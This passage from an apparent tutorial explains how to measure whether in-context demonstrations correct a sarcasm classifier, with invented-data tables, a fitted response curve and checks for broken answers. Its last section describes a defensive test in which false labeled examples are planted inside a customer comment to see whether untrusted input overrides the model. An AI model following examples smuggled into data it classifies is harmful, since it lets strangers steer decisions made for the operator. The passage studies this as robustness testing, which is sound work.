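Reporting loss alongside accuracy shows changes that don't alter the top answer, such as the overconfidence of the post-trained models in Spectrum Suite. It also shows partial progress during a correction. If demonstrations raise the probability of the right label from 1% to 40% but another label is still more likely, accuracy stays at zero while the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.9.

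The last control checks whether the model can recognise the answer the demonstrations call for. In their "can't" or "won't" test, Dierking and colleagues kept the recognition and steering prompts identical except for the task. They also presented the two answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities, so a habit of choosing the first option cancelled out.

For the sarcasm classifier, the engineer could show the model the demonstrations and a new comment, then ask which label a person following the same rule would choose. Repeating the test with flipped demonstrations would show whether the model can recognise both rules. If the model passes but still gives its old label when it classifies the comment, it has recognised the rule but not applied it. A failure is harder to interpret, because a strong tendency to give the old label can make the model fail this test even if it recognises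 the rule.

### A worked protocol

The following example combines these measures for one type of error, sarcastic praise that the classifier labels "positive". All its numbers are invented.

The engineer tests a base model and its post-trained version, each with 0, 4, 16, 32, 64 and 128 demonstrations. Half of the demonstrations are sarcastic comments labeled "negative", and half are sincere praise labeled "positive". The sincere ones stop the model from succeeding by calling everything negative, though they don't help it choose between reading literally and detecting sarcasm. The demonstration comments come from an airline and vary in wording. The test set has 200 sarcastic comments about flights and hotels. The engineer averages the results over 100 random sets of demonstrations, using the same sets for both checkpoints.

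For each test comment, the engineer records the probability of "negative". A version of Bigelow and colleagues' formula with an added ceiling c can describe the curve:

$$P(N)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-(b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha})}}$$

As before, b is the log prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how fast returns diminish. In this example α is 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of N. The table shows the base model's curve and three possible curves for the post-trained model.

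| Demonstrations (invented data) | Base | Post-trained, stronger prior | Post-trained, weaker evidence | Post-trained, low ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.4% | 20% | 9% |
| 4 | 50% | 1.5% | 26% | 23% |
| 16 | 80% | 5.7% | 33% | 36% |
| 32 | 93% | 16% | 40% | 42% |
| 64 | 99% | 50% | 50% | 44% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 91% | 64% | 45% |

The base model reaches the crossover point at about four demonstrations. The stronger prior and the weaker evidence both move that point to 64, but the curve changes late and rapidly with the stronger prior, and slowly and steadily with the weaker evidence.

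Sixteen demonstrations raise the odds of answering "negative" about sixteenfold for the model with the stronger prior, exactly as much as for the base model, but only double them for the model with weaker evidence (log-odds gains of 2.8 and 0.7). A test that looked only at the answers after 16 demonstrations would be badly misleading. The model with the stronger prior would look much harder to correct, because its probability of answering "negative" would be 5.7%, against 33% for the model with weaker evidence.

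These calculations need token probabilities. At a starting probability of 0.4%, sampling one answer for each of 200 comments would produce about one "negative", too few to estimate a slope. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the engineer can compare the checkpoints where the curve is between about 5% and 95%. From 16 to 128 demonstrations, the log-odds still rise by 5.1 with the stronger prior and by 1.3 with weaker evidence.

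In the last column, the model learns 45% of the comments as quickly as the base model does and never changes its answer on the rest. Some comments reach nearly 100% and others stay at zero, but their average looks like slow learning that gradually stops. The engineer should therefore plot the comments separately before fitting any curve. The recognition test can then show whether the model understands the comments on which its answer never changes.

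If post-training made the model uniformly overconfident, for example by multiplying all of the base model's log-odds by four, the model would also start at 0.4%, but it would reach 99.6% by 16 demonstrations, and its crossover point would stay at four. Its slope would be steeper, but it would be no easier to correct, so slopes should be read together with the crossover point.

The engineer can check the diagnosis by replacing the labels with several arbitrary pairs, so that both checkpoints would start near 50%. If each demonstration carries as much evidence as before, the model with the stronger prior should pick the demonstrated label with 80% probability after four demonstrations, like the base model. The model that gets less evidence from each demonstration should reach only 59%. This comparison doesn't require fitting a prior.

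That independence is useful because the fits are less certain than they look in the table. Arora and colleagues found that curves with and without a prior fitted real models about equally well, and α and γ can partly compensate for each other. Using the same α for both checkpoints makes them easier to compare, and repeating the fit with a few other values shows how much the result depends on that choice. Arora and colleagues also discarded the last tenth of each model's context window because many models performed worse there. A drop at 128 demonstrations may therefore come from the length of the prompt, which the engineer can test by padding a shorter prompt with irrelevant text.

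### Answers that should survive and examples that should lose

Even if the curve is steep, the correction may spoil other answers. The protocol therefore needs a second test set of comments that the model already labels correctly, particularly sincere praise that resembles the sarcastic comments. This table, again with invented numbers, compares the answers before and after the engineer adds 32 demonstrations.

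| Test set (invented data) | Right before | Errors fixed | Right answers broken | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 sarcastic comments | 40 | 80 of 160 | 2 of 40 | 118 |
| 200 sincere comments | 190 | 4 of 10 | 38 of 190 | 156 |

Overall accuracy rises from 57.5% to 68.5%. The demonstrations fix half the errors on sarcastic comments, but they also turn a fifth of the correct answers on sincere comments into errors. The test set contains far more sarcasm than the real comments do, so if most of the company's customers are sincere, this correction will do more harm than good. The engineer should set a limit on new errors before running the test, and weight the results for sarcastic and sincere comments by how often each kind occurs in practice.

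The second safeguard uses false demonstrations, because a high flipped-label following rate may mean that anyone's examples can override the model's prior. The engineer could put true demonstrations in the system prompt and false ones, such as obvious complaints labeled "positive", inside a customer comment that the model has to classify.

The model then has two response curves, one for each source of examples. Suppose the base model crosses over after four demonstrations from either source, while the post-trained model needs 16 from the operator and still hasn't followed the customer's after 128. Judged only by the operator's examples, post-training has made the model harder to correct. But an operator who reads comments from strangers might reasonably prefer the post-trained model, because 16 examples are easy to supply and the base model would follow any customer who typed four.
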